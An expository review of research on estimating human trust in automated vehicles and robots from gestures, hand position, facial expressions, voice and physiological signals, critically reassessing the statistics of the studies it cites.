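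Students who had talked face to face made predictions that were about 37% more accurate, a difference on the border of statistical significance. DeSteno's team then searched the videos for the gestures responsible, coding twelve kinds, such as smiling, nodding and looking away. The average frequency of four gestures predicted how many tokens a student gave, though none of the four did so on its own: touching the face, touching the hands, crossing the arms and leaning away. A student who made 20 more of these gestures in all than another student gave about 0.75 fewer tokens.

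The researchers chose four gestures out of twelve, which allows 495 possible groups. They based the choice partly on earlier knowledge about gestures and partly on which ones went with low giving among these same students, so the link they found may be partly due to chance. They called the experiment exploratory and tested the four gestures again with a robot.

Nexi is a humanoid robot with a movable face, arms and hands. Sixty-four people each talked to it for ten minutes, without knowing that two operators in another room controlled it. Nexi made each of the four gestures one to three times with 31 of them, and made neutral gestures with the other 33. The woman who spoke for Nexi did not have to know which gestures it was making. People who saw the four gestures rated Nexi about 0.7 points less trustworthy on a seven-point scale. People who rated it less trustworthy expected fewer tokens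 from it and gave it fewer. The gestures made no difference to how much people liked it.

This is good evidence that the gestures affect observers, but it is no evidence that they reveal trustworthiness, because they were scripted and Nexi was equally trustworthy with or without them. Designers could presumably also choose gestures that make a poor machine look dependable.

The experiment between people is harder to classify because it is not clear what the tokens measure. DeSteno's team took a generous player to be trustworthy, while Lee and colleagues took the same player to be trusting. A student who keeps all four tokens might be distrustful and expect nothing from her partner, or she might be untrustworthy, expecting to receive four tokens and wanting the $12. The students' predictions of what they would receive could distinguish these motives, but the researchers used the predictions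 only to measure how well people judge strangers.

### Predicting the number of tokens

Lee and colleagues combined 20 pairs of students from the earlier research with 36 pairs from another study, for a total of 112 students. Their program predicted how many tokens each student would give based on how often and for how long the student and their partner made the four gestures.

| Method | Average error, in tokens |
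|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 1.46 |
| The partner's own prediction | 1.00 |
| Always guessing two tokens | 0.83 |
| Program using the four gestures | 0.74 |
| The same program, with the order of gestures added | 0.71 |

Lee and colleagues emphasise that the program did better than people, but always guessing two tokens also did better than people. The students underestimated each other, expecting an average of 2.28 tokens when the average gift was 2.58, and they could not have known that two was the most common gift.

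The program is therefore best compared with always guessing two. Its first version did not reliably beat that guess after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. To improve it, they fitted statistical models of gesture sequences to two groups, students who gave two tokens and students who gave all four. A sequence simulated from the two-token model had several of the four gestures in a row, whereas in the four-token sequence they mostly occurred singly, between smiles and other friendlier gestures. Adding information about such runs cut the error to 0.71, reliably better than always guessing two, but only by 0.12 tokens.

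Even that figure probably makes the program look more accurate than it is, because Lee and colleagues found the runs by studying the same students on whom they then tested the program. They also tried two other additions, but left them out after the error rose to 0.80 and 0.83. A fair test would need new pairs of strangers.

The program used gestures to predict how much a student would give her partner, as a measure of trust. Removing the partner's gestures from the data reduced its accuracy more than removing the student's own. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because the partner's behaviour strongly influences the student's decision. When a driver or plant operator works with an automated system, the system is the partner, and most such systems don't gesture. A program estimating the person's trust would therefore lack the more useful of the two sources.

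Which gestures predicted giving also depended on what people expected. In a further experiment with 32 students, the researchers told participants that the average gift was one token. The combination of leaning forward, smiling, and keeping the arms open or in the lap predicted higher giving. When Lee and colleagues added these friendlier gestures to the original program, its predictions got worse. They think signs of reluctance are informative where most people cooperate, and signs of warmth are informative where most people don't. With so few students, the link between the friendlier gestures and giving may also have been due to chance.

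### Catching a liar at cards

In *Your Robot is Watching*, Surendran and Wagner tested more directly whether gestures reveal the sender's trustworthiness. Ten people played a card game in which they put a card face down and named its suit, truthfully or not, and an opponent then accepted or challenged the claim. The opponent was a computer, a person or a robot. Over 466 rounds, two coders noted gestures and expressions, including glances, smiles and movements of the lips and eyebrows.

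The program modelled each player as having a habitual sequence of movements when lying, and updated its estimate of that sequence after every round. It was right about 95% of the time with simulated players who had such a habit, but 53% of the time with human players, which is hardly better than chance if half the claims were lies.

The coders also judged whether each player was lying, and learned the answer after every video. They too were right 53% of the time. Their notes on gestures differed considerably, so the program may have had poor data. But the coders watched the videos and could use anything they saw. If the players had reliable tells, neither the program nor the coders were able to use them.

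The researchers also noticed that people were livelier in front of the robot and very sombre in front of the computer, though they give no measurements of this. People without an audience may make few expressive gestures, whatever they think of the machine. This is a problem for applying research on conversation to a control room, where an operator may spend a shift looking at displays.

### Hands on the wheel

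A driver's hands are a more promising signal in one respect, because she needs them to take control. If she doubts the automated steering, she has reason to keep them ready.

Yu, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement and prediction of driver trust in automated vehicle technologies*, studied drivers on public roads with two systems, one that warns when the car leaves its lane and one that helps to keep it there. They sorted the drivers into three groups using both their trust ratings and how often they used such systems. Drivers tended to hold the top of the wheel in the lowest trust group, the middle in the middle group, and the bottom in the highest group.

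The researchers also recorded how the hands moved between positions. If $n_{ij}$ is the number of times a driver's hands go from position $i$ to position $j$ between one observation and the next, the estimated chance of that move is

$$p_{ij}=\frac{n_{ij}}{\sum_k n_{ik}}$$

These chances contain information that the total time spent in each position does not. A driver who holds the top of the wheel for half an hour and then the bottom for half an hour spends as much time in each position as one who switches every minute, but the second driver's hands are much more likely to move at any given moment. A program using the full set of chances assigned drivers to the correct trust group about 80% of the time.

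Some of that accuracy comes from the program's other inputs, which included each driver's age and gender and the system in use. Trust differed with age and gender. The groups were also defined partly by how often people used the systems, so the program was predicting habit as well as attitude. And because a lane-departure warning doesn't steer, a driver who holds the bottom of the wheel may just find it comfortable, and her grip may be weak evidence of what she would do in a car that steers for her.

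Petkac, Sato and colleagues, in *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation*, applied the method to 25 drivers in a simulated car that steered itself. Each driver went through eight near misses. The researchers scored hand position from 1 to 5 at five moments around a collision alert. A driver scored 1 with both hands resting off the wheel, 2 with a hand hovering over it, and 3, 4 or 5 with a hand on the lower, middle or upper part of the wheel. A higher score was supposed to mean less trust.

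The car behaved the same way for everyone, but the instructions differed. The researchers told the Level 2 group to keep their hands on the wheel, a foot over the brake and their attention on the road. They told the Level 3 group that the simulation would handle all the driving, but that they should be ready to take over if prompted. The Level 2 group's hands averaged 3.60 and the Level 3 group's 2.45, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.007). Petkac and colleagues conclude that the Level 2 drivers trusted the car less.

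A simpler explanation is that they followed their instructions. Anyone who keeps a hand on the wheel scores at least 3. Suppose half the drivers in each group like to hold the middle of the wheel and half would rather rest their hands in their laps. Without an instruction to hold the wheel, they average 2.5. If they are told to hold it, the second half move their hands to the bottom of the wheel and the average rises to 3.5. This nearly reproduces the result without any difference in trust. Petkac and colleagues warn that obedience may have affected the comparison, but they mention only the instruction to the Level 3 group, which seems the less serious problem.

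The questionnaires don't support the trust explanation either. Each driver filled in two trust scales after the drives, and neither showed a reliable difference between the groups. Almost all the correlations between hand position and parts of the scales were between −0.38 and 0.16, and could be due to chance. The exception was a correlation of −0.65 in the Level 3 group between hand height and a measure of distrust. Drivers who reported less distrust held their hands higher, which is the opposite of what the trust explanation predicts. With five aspects of trust across the two scales and two groups of about a dozen drivers each, one such result may well be due to chance.

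Petkac and colleagues interpret the disagreement as a sign that hand height reflects aspects of trust that questionnaires miss. For example, drivers may have forgotten by the end how they felt during a near miss, though the researchers say they have no direct evidence for this. But the two measures would also disagree if hand height did not measure trust, and the experiment does not favour either explanation.

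They also report that drivers raised their hands as each collision approached, and interpret this as a sign of falling trust. The change was tiny, with a generalised eta squared (roughly the share of variation that a factor accounts for) of 0.0006, or 0.06%. The published p-value of 0.03 also appears to be wrong. The test statistic was F = 2.86, and the researchers reduced its degrees of freedom from 4 and 92 to 1.69 and 39.01 because their measurements violated one of the test's assumptions. With the corrected values, p is about 0.08, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The published p-value matches the uncorrected degrees of freedom.

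Even a large rise would have been ambiguous, because a driver who sees another car pulling out may reach for the wheel however much she trusts the automation. Holding the wheel also does not make a driver ready to use it. Pipkorn and colleagues found that it did not reduce crashes on the Volvo test track.

### Working beside a robot arm

Unlike a seated driver, a person working beside a robot can move towards it or away from it. Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, used such movements to estimate trust in a robot arm that helped people mix chemicals. The participant held out a beaker while the arm brought over a second one and poured its contents into the first. The researchers told participants that the chemicals were hazardous, but the beakers held coarse salt.

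The 14 participants did this 16 times each. An algorithm varied how long the arm took to arrive (5 to 10 seconds), how far it stayed from the body (52 to 65 cm) and how high it poured from. After each new movement, participants compared it with their favourite so far and chose the one that increased their trust more. This gave 15 choices per person, or 210 in all. The program had to predict each choice from sensor data.

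The data about the person included how far her head moved from its starting position, how much she faced the work, how closely the speed of her hand matched the arm's, and how long after the arm she began to move. Two other measures described the smoothness and curvature of the arm's path. The best version of the program predicted 84.07% of choices correctly.

Because 210 choices are not many for training a program, Campagna and colleagues added 630 artificial ones. They drew the measurements at random from distributions that matched the real data, and gave each artificial case the most common choice among the five real cases nearest to it. They describe doing this before dividing the data for training and testing. If the test data also included artificial cases, about three quarters of its answers came from this simple rule, which a program could learn without learning anything about trust.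 A program that got 90% of the artificial cases right and only 66% of the real ones would still score 84%. They also did not divide the data by participant, so the program could be trained on some of a person's choices and tested on others.

The choices are also an indirect measure of trust. They record which of two movements a person preferred, so the program could identify every preference correctly without showing how much that person trusted the arm. People may also prefer a movement because it finishes the job sooner.

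That possibility is awkward for the measure that affected the program's predictions most, reaction time. Campagna and colleagues calculate it as

$$\Delta t=\frac{|t_H-t_R|}{\tau}$$

where $t_H$ is when the person starts to move, $t_R$ is when the arm starts, and $\tau$ is how long the arm takes. If a participant always starts one second after the arm, her score is 0.2 when the arm takes five seconds and 0.1 when it takes ten. Her score has halved, but she reacted just as quickly. The arm's speed was one of the things participants were choosing between, so the program may have used "reaction time" partly to work out how fast the arm was moving.

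Researchers disagree about which changes in distance indicate trust. Campagna and colleagues cite studies in which people who were uneasy about a robot moved around more, and others in which people who lacked confidence in it froze until it had finished. In their own data, more head movement was associated with a preference for the new path, which fits the studies of freezing. But a participant might also move her head to see into the beaker, or lean back from a chemical she believed was dangerous while trusting the arm not to spill it.

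In *Human-Robot Proxemics*, Mumm and Mutlu (2011) let people choose how close to stand to a robot. People who disliked the robot kept further away when it looked at them more, while people who liked it did not. Distance therefore reflects some attitude towards the robot, but that attitude may not be trust. Trust can change without liking changing, as it did when people who met Nexi trusted it less after it crossed its arms but didn't like it any less.

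### Faces

Campagna and colleagues had previously estimated trust from facial expressions alone, in a similar chemical task. Researchers commonly begin analysing faces by dividing expressions into *action units*. These are the visible facial muscle movements numbered in the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. Action unit 4 lowers the brows, 6 raises the cheeks and 12 pulls up the corners of the mouth. A coder or a program can note that a driver lowered her brows for two seconds without deciding whether she was angry, puzzled or squinting at the sun.

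Estimating trust from a movement usually takes two inferences, first from the movement to an emotion and then from the emotion to trust. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, reviews the evidence for the first. It concludes that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But people also express the same emotion in many other ways, which vary with culture and situation, and a scowl may accompany a different emotion or none.

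A behaviour can be linked to trust and still be of little use for judging one person's trust at a given moment. Suppose a driver distrusts her car for one minute in ten, and frowns in 30% of those minutes and 10% of the others. In 100 minutes, she would frown in three of the ten minutes of distrust and in nine of the other 90. A system that treated every frown as distrust would be wrong three times out of four, and it would miss seven of the ten minutes of distrust.

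Some researchers are more optimistic about expressions. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021) used a program to analyse six million videos from 144 countries and found that people in different parts of the world tend to make the same expressions in similar contexts. Their results suggest that cultures have more in common than Barrett's review might lead readers to expect. But the videos came with no record of what anyone felt, and a tendency across millions of videos doesn't establish how often a program would interpret an individual driver's frown correctly.

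The step from emotion to trust has had less attention and may be the weaker one. A driver can be angry at a lorry and still trust her car. The high-trust and low-trust drivers on the Volvo test track differed in how soon they steered but not in how soon they looked surprised, so a camera on their faces would have missed the difference.

### Voices

Researchers can also measure the pitch, loudness, speed and pauses of a person's speech without analysing the words. Stress tends to raise pitch. Elkins and Derrick (2013), in *The Sound of Trust*, had people answer questions from an animated interviewer on a screen. Early in the conversation, higher pitch was associated with lower trust in the interviewer, but the relation changed as the conversation continued. A program that used the same rule throughout to estimate trust from pitch would therefore have become less accurate.

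Noise also complicates the use of voice, because people speak louder and at a higher pitch to be heard. A driver who opens a window may therefore sound more anxious than she is. Voice can be measured only while someone is speaking, and a driver may give her car two commands in an hour, neither of them when the steering begins to drift.

### Differences between people

People differ so much in their gestures that applying one standard to everyone would often measure habit rather than trust. In DeSteno's face-to-face conversations, one student touched their face 20 times in five minutes and another never did. Students crossed their arms between 0 and 14 times and smiled between 4 and 31 times.

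A signal can differ between people in direction as well as size. Campagna and colleagues compared two of their participants in detail. For one participant, the program linked paying less attention to the work during a new movement with preferring that movement, while for the other it linked preference with paying more attention. Each person made only 15 choices, so the contrast may not be stable. If it is, a program trained on both people together could learn a rule that is wrong for one of them.

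Culture may add further differences, but these studies provide almost no evidence about it. Lee and colleagues recruited undergraduates at one university in Boston, Petkac and colleagues recruited at one in Virginia, and Campagna and colleagues used students and staff at their own institute in Italy. Lee and colleagues expect their program to do worse in other settings, such as a job interview, because it has no information about culture, age or the social situation.

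A program could compare how a driver sits and holds the wheel with how she usually does. This would remove much of the variation that comes from habit, but it would also remove any steady level of trust. A driver who has distrusted her car since she bought it may grip the top of the wheel on every trip, and the program would record that grip as normal. It might detect that her trust had dropped in fog, which would help in measuring resolution, but it could not show whether she trusted the car too little to begin with.

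## Skin, heart and brain signals

Researchers have tried to estimate trust from skin, heart and brain signals partly because people have little control over them. A driver can rest her hands in her lap to look relaxed, for example, but she can't easily stop them from sweating. Sensors can also record these signals while a person sits still and says nothing.

Kohn and colleagues set out the usual argument for measuring trust from bodily signals. People feel less stress and put in less effort when they work with a partner they trust. Stress and effort change the body, for instance by making the hands sweat and the heart beat faster, so a person who shows few of these changes probably trusts her partner.

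The last step, from the body back to trust, is the weakest. *Arousal*, the body's state of alertness, also rises with excitement and workload, and heat or movement can make people sweat without any change in mood. Suppose a driver's arousal $A$ depends on her distrust $D$ and the amount of traffic $W$. Between two moments, it changes by

$$\Delta A=b\,\Delta D+c\,\Delta W$$

where $b$ and $c$ are the strengths of the two effects. Say that each point of distrust raises her skin's conductance by 0.5 units, and that moving from light to heavy traffic raises it by 1 unit. If her trust stays the same as she joins a busy motorway, a program that ignores traffic will conclude that she has lost two points of trust. If the car copes so well that she gains two points of trust, the two effects cancel out and the program will detect no change.

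The first step has exceptions too, because people can distrust a machine without feeling anxious. An operator who no longer trusts an automatic controller and runs the pump by hand has little reason to be anxious about the controller.

Experimenters therefore have to change people's trust while keeping everything else the same. This is hard because the easiest way to lower trust in a machine is to make it fail, and failures are alarming or annoying in themselves.

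### What the sensors record

| Signal | What the sensor records | Typical timescale | Other common influences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodermal activity | How well the skin conducts electricity | Seconds for a peak, minutes for the overall level | Heat, movement, excitement, effort |
| Heart rate | Beats per minute | Seconds | Exercise, posture, talking |
| Heart rate variability | Differences in the time between beats | Usually minutes | Breathing, age, fitness |
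| Skin temperature | Warmth of the skin, often on a finger or the face | Tens of seconds to minutes | Air temperature, blood flow after exercise |
| EEG | Voltages on the scalp | Thousandths of a second | Blinks, muscle activity, tiredness |
| fNIRS and fMRI | Oxygen in the brain's blood supply | Several seconds | Movement, almost any mental work |

An electrodermal activity sensor applies a small fixed voltage between two electrodes, usually on the fingers, and records the current. Conductance is the current divided by the voltage, so half a volt that drives 5 microamps through the skin gives a conductance of 10 microsiemens. The recording shows a slowly changing level with brief peaks, which may follow an event such as a horn blast. Johansen and Henriksen (2019), in *Affect-Based Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, give a typical delay of 1.35 seconds between a question and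 the skin's response. They also point out that pleasant and unpleasant events both increase sweating. The sensor therefore can't distinguish a driver who is enjoying a fast bend from one who is afraid of it.

Heart rate variability is less familiar. Even a steady heart doesn't beat at exactly equal intervals, and the differences tend to shrink under stress. If $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the times between successive beats, a common measure is

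$$\text{variability}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(x_{i+1}-x_i)^2}$$

Intervals between heartbeats of 800, 850, 790 and 840 milliseconds give a variability of 54 milliseconds. Intervals of 815, 825, 815 and 825 milliseconds give only 10 milliseconds, although the average heart rate is about 73 beats a minute in both cases. Real recordings need many more beats, because one irregular beat can distort a short recording. They also need some control over breathing, since the heart speeds up and slows down with each breath.

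Stress can lower skin temperature by narrowing the blood vessels in the fingers, but cold air can lower it too. Kohn and colleagues found four kinds of physiological measure in the automation literature, and skin temperature was not one of them, so there is less evidence linking it to trust than for the other signals.

### Skin conductance in drivers

The best-known evidence for using skin conductance to estimate trust comes from *Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity* (Walker, Wang and colleagues, 2019). Drivers who reported more trust in an automated vehicle watched the road less, paid more attention to another task and had lower electrodermal activity. Gaze and electrodermal activity together predicted trust ratings better than either did alone.

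How much a second signal can add depends on how far it repeats the first. Let $g$ and $s$ be the correlations of gaze and skin conductance with trust, and $q$ their correlation with each other. Together they account for a share of the variation in trust equal to

$$R^2=\frac{g^2+s^2-2gsq}{1-q^2}$$

Suppose $g$ and $s$ are both −0.5, so that each signal alone accounts for 25% of the variation. If the signals are uncorrelated, the pair accounts for 50%. If their correlation is 0.5, this drops to 33%, and at 0.9 it is only 26%.

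Gaze and skin conductance probably carry some of the same information about trust. A driver who is watching the road will see a lorry pull out and may be startled, while one absorbed in another task will miss it. Skin conductance may therefore reflect what the driver sees, and add little about trust that can't be learned from gaze. Together, the two signals predicted trust better than gaze alone, which suggests that skin conductance added something. However, adding a signal never worsens this kind of fit to the same data, so a stronger test would use new drivers. Effort on the other task doesn't seem to explain the result, because effort should raise electrodermal activity, but the drivers who attended more to that task had lower activity.

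Wang, one of the co-authors, had looked for the same link in a thesis. In *Gaze behavior, skin conductance, and trust in automation* (Wang, 2018), one group rode in a simulated car that drove perfectly and another in one that drove poorly. Wang predicted that both gaze and skin conductance would be related to trust, but concluded only that gaze appeared to be a reliable indicator. The design also shows how hard it is to change trust alone. People in a car that drives badly may trust it less, but they are also frightened more often, which would make them sweat more even if their trust hadn't changed.

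*Persona-PhysioSync AV* describes an experiment by Mühl and colleagues in which people experienced the same route with a human driver and an automated one. They trusted the human more, and their skin conductance was consistent with their ratings. The difference can't be due to the route, but it might be due to novelty, since most people have spent far more time with human drivers.

Johansen and Henriksen found no significant correlation between people's trust in a robot and their skin response, heart rate or pupil size. Their participants performed tasks with the robot while it moved at various speeds. There may still be a modest link, but not one strong enough to show up in every experiment.

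Part of the problem is that researchers seldom ask participants about their trust. In *Effects of an Unexpected and Expected Event on Older Adults’ Autonomic Arousal*, a wristband recorded skin conductance four times a second, but participants rated their trust only once per journey, at the end. A ten-minute journey would produce 2,400 skin readings and one rating. If the readings peaked when the car stopped unexpectedly, researchers couldn't tell from that rating whether trust fell at the same moment.

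### Heart signals

Kohn and colleagues describe an experiment that included heart rate in a combined measure of trust in a self-driving car. The researchers expected an accident to raise heart rate less in people who trusted the car. The combined measure worked, but that doesn't show how much heart rate contributed.

The opposite prediction is also reasonable. A passenger who distrusts the car may be tense throughout the journey and already braced when the accident happens, while one who trusts it is calm until the accident shocks them. A high heart rate before the accident would then indicate distrust, and a large rise during it would indicate trust.

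Heart rate variability has been a less successful measure of trust. Kohn and colleagues report that it captured trust between people when combined with other bodily signals, but that attempts to use it to measure trust in automation had limited success. A later experiment, *In the Rough* (Tenhundfeld, Forsyth and colleagues, 2024), compared several measures of trust in people riding in a self-driving golf cart. Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* that heart rate and heart rate variability in this experiment showed little agreement with what people reported or did.

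Tenhundfeld and colleagues suggested that different timescales made the measures hard to combine. They measured heart signals over about 20 seconds after an incident. In that time a driver may take the wheel, see that nothing is wrong and let go, so a single figure would average the driver's alarm and relief. Stites and colleagues offer another explanation, that heart signals may reflect stress or workload more than trust. If so, faster measurement wouldn't solve the problem.

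### Classifying trust from brain and skin signals

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record the voltages that large groups of brain cells produce together. *A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines* (Akash, Hu and colleagues, 2018) combined EEG with skin conductance to recognise trust in real time.

The researchers analysed data from 45 people who imagined driving a car with an obstacle sensor. On each trial, the sensor reported either an obstacle or a clear road, the participant chose "trust" or "distrust", and the screen showed whether the choice was correct. In one block of trials the sensor was always right, and in another it was right half the time. The researchers kept the room at 22 to 23°C and asked participants to hold their hands still, which removed two common causes of misleading skin readings.

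The researchers cut the recordings between each report and the participant's answer into overlapping one-second windows, about 129 per person. They labelled every window from the reliable block "trust" and every window from the faulty block "distrust". Their program then predicted each window's label from features such as the strength of brain activity at particular frequencies.

A general version, which used the same 12 features for everyone, was right 71.22% of the time on average. A customised version, which used features chosen separately for each participant, usually four or five, was right 78.55% of the time. Accuracy varied greatly between participants, from 62% to 100% for the customised version.

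Akash and colleagues don't state a chance level, but their results imply one. In the larger of two groups of participants, the general version recognised 64% of the trust windows and 75% of the distrust windows, and was right 70.5% of the time overall. These figures are consistent only if about 56% of the windows were labelled distrust. Their other results give estimates between 55% and 59%. A program that always answered "distrust" would therefore have been right a little over half the time, about 15 percentage points less often than the general version.

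Even the general version would need labelled recordings from each new user, because the researchers used the same 12 features for everyone but trained a separate program on each person's data. This may be unavoidable, since brain signals vary so much between people. In the customised version, which used features selected for each person, only 11 of the 149 candidates were useful for at least four of the 45 participants. *Monitoring Trust in Human-Machine Interactions for Public Sector Applications* (2020) similarly notes that the ten features in an earlier study by the same group probably would not suit everyone.

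The figures are also likely to be too high. Neighbouring windows shared half of their recording, but the researchers assigned windows to training and testing at random, so each neighbour of a test window had about an 80% chance of being in the training data. The customised version has a further advantage because the researchers chose each person's features using the same windows they tested the program on. The general version avoids this second problem for 12 participants whose data the researchers did not use to choose features, and it was 73% accurate for them.

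A more basic problem is that each person's trust windows all came from one block and their distrust windows from the other. EEG recordings can drift as people tire or electrodes shift, so a program could do well just by telling early windows from late ones. Some participants had the reliable block first and others the faulty one, which would have helped if one program had learned from everybody, but each person had a separate program. The experiment also had a third phase, in which the sensor switched irregularly between reliable and faulty, but the researchers left it out of this analysis. Testing the programs on that phase would have made it much harder for them to succeed by detecting drift.

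Even if the programs detected the sensor's reliability, they may have done so through something other than trust. A participant who receives unreliable reports has to think harder about each answer and often learns that the answer was wrong. In an experiment on text chat that Akash and colleagues cite, Khawaji and colleagues found that both trust and mental workload affected skin conductance. But skin conductance provided only one of the general version's 12 features, and EEG provided the other 11. EEG was the most reliable signal in *Psychophysiological Modelling of Trust in Technology*, which compared programs trained on different signals.

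Akash and colleagues think it does little harm if the program mistakes trust for distrust, because a machine using it would be meant to increase trust. This is true only if people trust the machine too little, since the same mistake would lead the machine to encourage more trust in someone who already trusts it too much.

### How the brain responds to a machine's errors

An *event-related potential* is the brain's electrical response to a particular event, such as a wrong answer appearing on a screen. It is small compared with the rest of the brain's activity, so researchers average the recordings from many similar events. If unrelated activity varies by $\sigma$ on each occasion, its typical size in an average of $n$ occasions is

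$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If a machine's error produces a response of 5 microvolts and unrelated activity varies by 20 microvolts, averaging over 16 errors leaves noise as large as the response. It takes 64 errors to halve that noise. A driver whose car made that many errors would probably already know that she didn't trust it, so this method is better suited to studying what trust does in the brain than to monitoring someone at work.

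Researchers already knew that the brain responds in several ways to a person's own errors. About 50 milliseconds after someone presses the wrong button, a negative voltage, the *error-related negativity*, appears towards the front of the head. A positive response, the *error positivity*, follows about 200 to 300 milliseconds after the press. A later positive response further back on the head resembles one that occurs whenever people notice something rare and relevant to their task.

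De Visser and colleagues asked whether a machine's errors produce the first two responses in someone who is only watching, and whether trust affects them. Stites and colleagues adapted the experiment with 24 of their fellow employees at Sandia National Laboratories. Participants first did a *flanker task*, identifying the middle letter in a row such as HHSHH while ignoring its neighbours. Then they watched what they believed was a machine-learning algorithm doing the same task. They saw the middle letter in white, followed by the algorithm's answer in yellow.

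Each participant watched four blocks of 160 answers. The algorithm was right 90% of the time in two blocks and 60% in the other two. In one block at each accuracy level, it was also better at one letter than the other, for example 80% right on S and 40% on H. The researchers told half the participants about this bias in advance. After each block, participants rated their trust in the algorithm from 1 to 5.

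| Response to the algorithm's answers | De Visser and colleagues | Stites and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Early negative | Larger for errors, whatever the algorithm's reliability | No difference between errors and correct answers |
| Middle positive | Larger for errors, and larger with the 90% algorithm | Larger for errors, whatever the algorithm's reliability |
| Late positive | Not reported | Larger for errors, especially by the 90% algorithm |

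In both experiments, the brain responded differently to errors than to correct answers, but the response that depended on reliability was not the same in the two experiments. Stites and colleagues used letters instead of De Visser's arrows, which may explain the difference, although they hadn't expected the change to matter.

People trusted the 90% algorithm more than the 60% algorithm, and its errors produced a larger late response, but this difference may have nothing to do with trust. The 90% algorithm's errors were also rarer (16 per block, compared with 64), and rare events produce a larger response of this kind in many tasks that involve no machine. Stites and colleagues attribute the late response largely to surprise.

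An algorithm that was right only 10% of the time would help separate the two explanations. People would be unlikely to trust it much, and its correct answers would be rare. If those answers produced a large late response, the response would be tracking surprise.

The biased blocks provide some further evidence that the late response doesn't closely follow trust. Participants trusted the 60% algorithm's answers more for its better letter than for its worse one, but their brain responses to errors on the two letters did not differ reliably. Telling people about the bias made no difference to their ratings or their brain responses. However, in the biased 90% block, the algorithm made only four errors on its better letter, too few to measure a small response accurately.

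Stites and colleagues also calculated 12 correlations between brain responses and trust ratings, one for each type of response in each block. The only one they report as statistically significant was in the biased 60% block, where people with a larger late response to errors trusted the algorithm less (r = −0.486, p = 0.032 after correction for multiple tests). The correction seems too lenient. With 24 people, a correlation of this size has an uncorrected two-sided p-value of about 0.016, so correcting for the four blocks should give about 0.064, and correcting for all 12 tests about 0.19. With either correction, none of the correlations is significant at the usual 0.05 level.

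If the correlation is real, it makes the late response harder to use. The response was larger in the block with the algorithm people trusted more, but within a single block it was larger in people who trusted the algorithm less. De Visser and colleagues had found a larger middle response to errors in people with more trust, perhaps because the errors surprised them more. A large response to an error could therefore come from someone who trusted the machine and was surprised, or from someone who took the error seriously and thought less of the machine afterward.

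Participants also had nothing at stake, since they never had to use the algorithm's answers, so their ratings may reflect how accurate they thought it was more than how much they trusted it.

### Whether later work changes the 2021 advice

In their 2021 review, Kohn and colleagues advised against using electrodermal activity or heart rate variability as a primary measure of trust until there was more evidence that they worked. They thought skin and heart measures were unlikely ever to correlate more than moderately with trust, and would work best in stressful situations where trust brings relief. They were more hopeful about brain measures, but recommended them mainly to researchers studying how trust works, not for routine experiments.

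Two of the brain measures that Kohn and colleagues reviewed track blood oxygen. Active brain areas need more oxygen, and the blood supply responds over several seconds. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures this response throughout the brain but requires the person to lie still in a scanner. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) uses a wearable device that shines light through the scalp, but it reaches only the outer parts of the brain. They cite fMRI studies that identified areas involved in watching machines make errors and in complying with automation, and fNIRS work on suspicion and trust. The same areas take part in other kinds of thinking, so their activity, like sweating palms, is not specific to trust.

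The golf-cart experiment strengthened the case against relying on heart measures. The 2026 experiment by Stites and colleagues didn't test skin or heart measures, so it gives no reason to relax the advice about them. Its weak correlations support the recommendation to keep brain measures out of routine use for now.

Another experiment also gives reason for caution. *Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles Under Distinct Driving Styles* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) recorded EEG from 13 people in a driving simulator. The car first drove normally, then aggressively or hesitantly, and each participant experienced both styles in random order. When aggressive, the car clipped kerbs and took corners too fast; when hesitant, it crept forward, braked too early and stopped for too long.

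Compared with normal driving, aggressive and hesitant driving both weakened brain activity at the front of the head in all four frequency bands. But only aggressive driving significantly reduced trust (p < 0.01, versus p = 0.77 for hesitant driving). A program that treated weaker frontal activity as distrust would therefore have reported distrust during hesitant driving, although participants' own ratings showed little distrust.

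Li and colleagues interpret the two patterns as different ways distrust can arise, but call the results preliminary. With 13 participants, the experiment could have missed a small drop in trust during hesitant driving. Mental effort could also have contributed to the patterns, because it changes frontal activity and a car that behaves oddly takes effort to follow. Tiredness or growing familiarity with the simulator could have contributed too, because the normal drive always came first.

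## Training and testing a model that recognises trust

No single signal separates distrust from effort, fear or habit, so researchers often record several at once and train a program to find the combination associated with trust. They cut the recordings into short *windows* and summarise each in a few numbers, called *features*, such as the average skin conductance and how much it varied. Each window also gets a label, usually the trust rating the person gave at about that time. A learning algorithm then searches for a rule that predicts the labels from the features, and the researchers test the rule on windows they left out of training.

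Suppose a driver rates her trust in her car at 4 out of 5 after a journey. One time window from the journey might combine a skin conductance of 6 microsiemens, 40% of the time spent looking at the road, and the label 4. The label is the program's only information about her trust. If she gave a 4 to please the researchers, the program will learn to predict her polite answer instead of her actual trust.

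### What the labels measure

Many researchers get their labels by asking the questions Muir used in her pasteurisation experiments: how predictable and dependable a machine is, how much faith the person has in it, and how much they trust it overall. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published a widely used alternative in 2000, in which people rate twelve statements about a system from 1 to 7. Five statements express distrust, such as that the system is deceptive, and seven express trust, such as that it is dependable.

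Critics argue that this scale biases answers in a positive direction. One possible reason is that the distrust statements come first. A driver who has just denied that her lane-keeping system is deceptive may be more inclined to agree that it is dependable. If the bias adds half a point to every rating, a model trained on the ratings will overestimate everyone's trust by half a point, and a test against the same scale can't reveal the error. Random errors do less harm because they partly cancel out over many ratings.

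Walker and colleagues advise researchers to keep the original wording of a validated questionnaire, and to rely on a single question only when there is no alternative. But people can't answer twelve questions every half minute while supervising a car, so researchers either ask something cruder or ask rarely and assume trust stayed the same in between.

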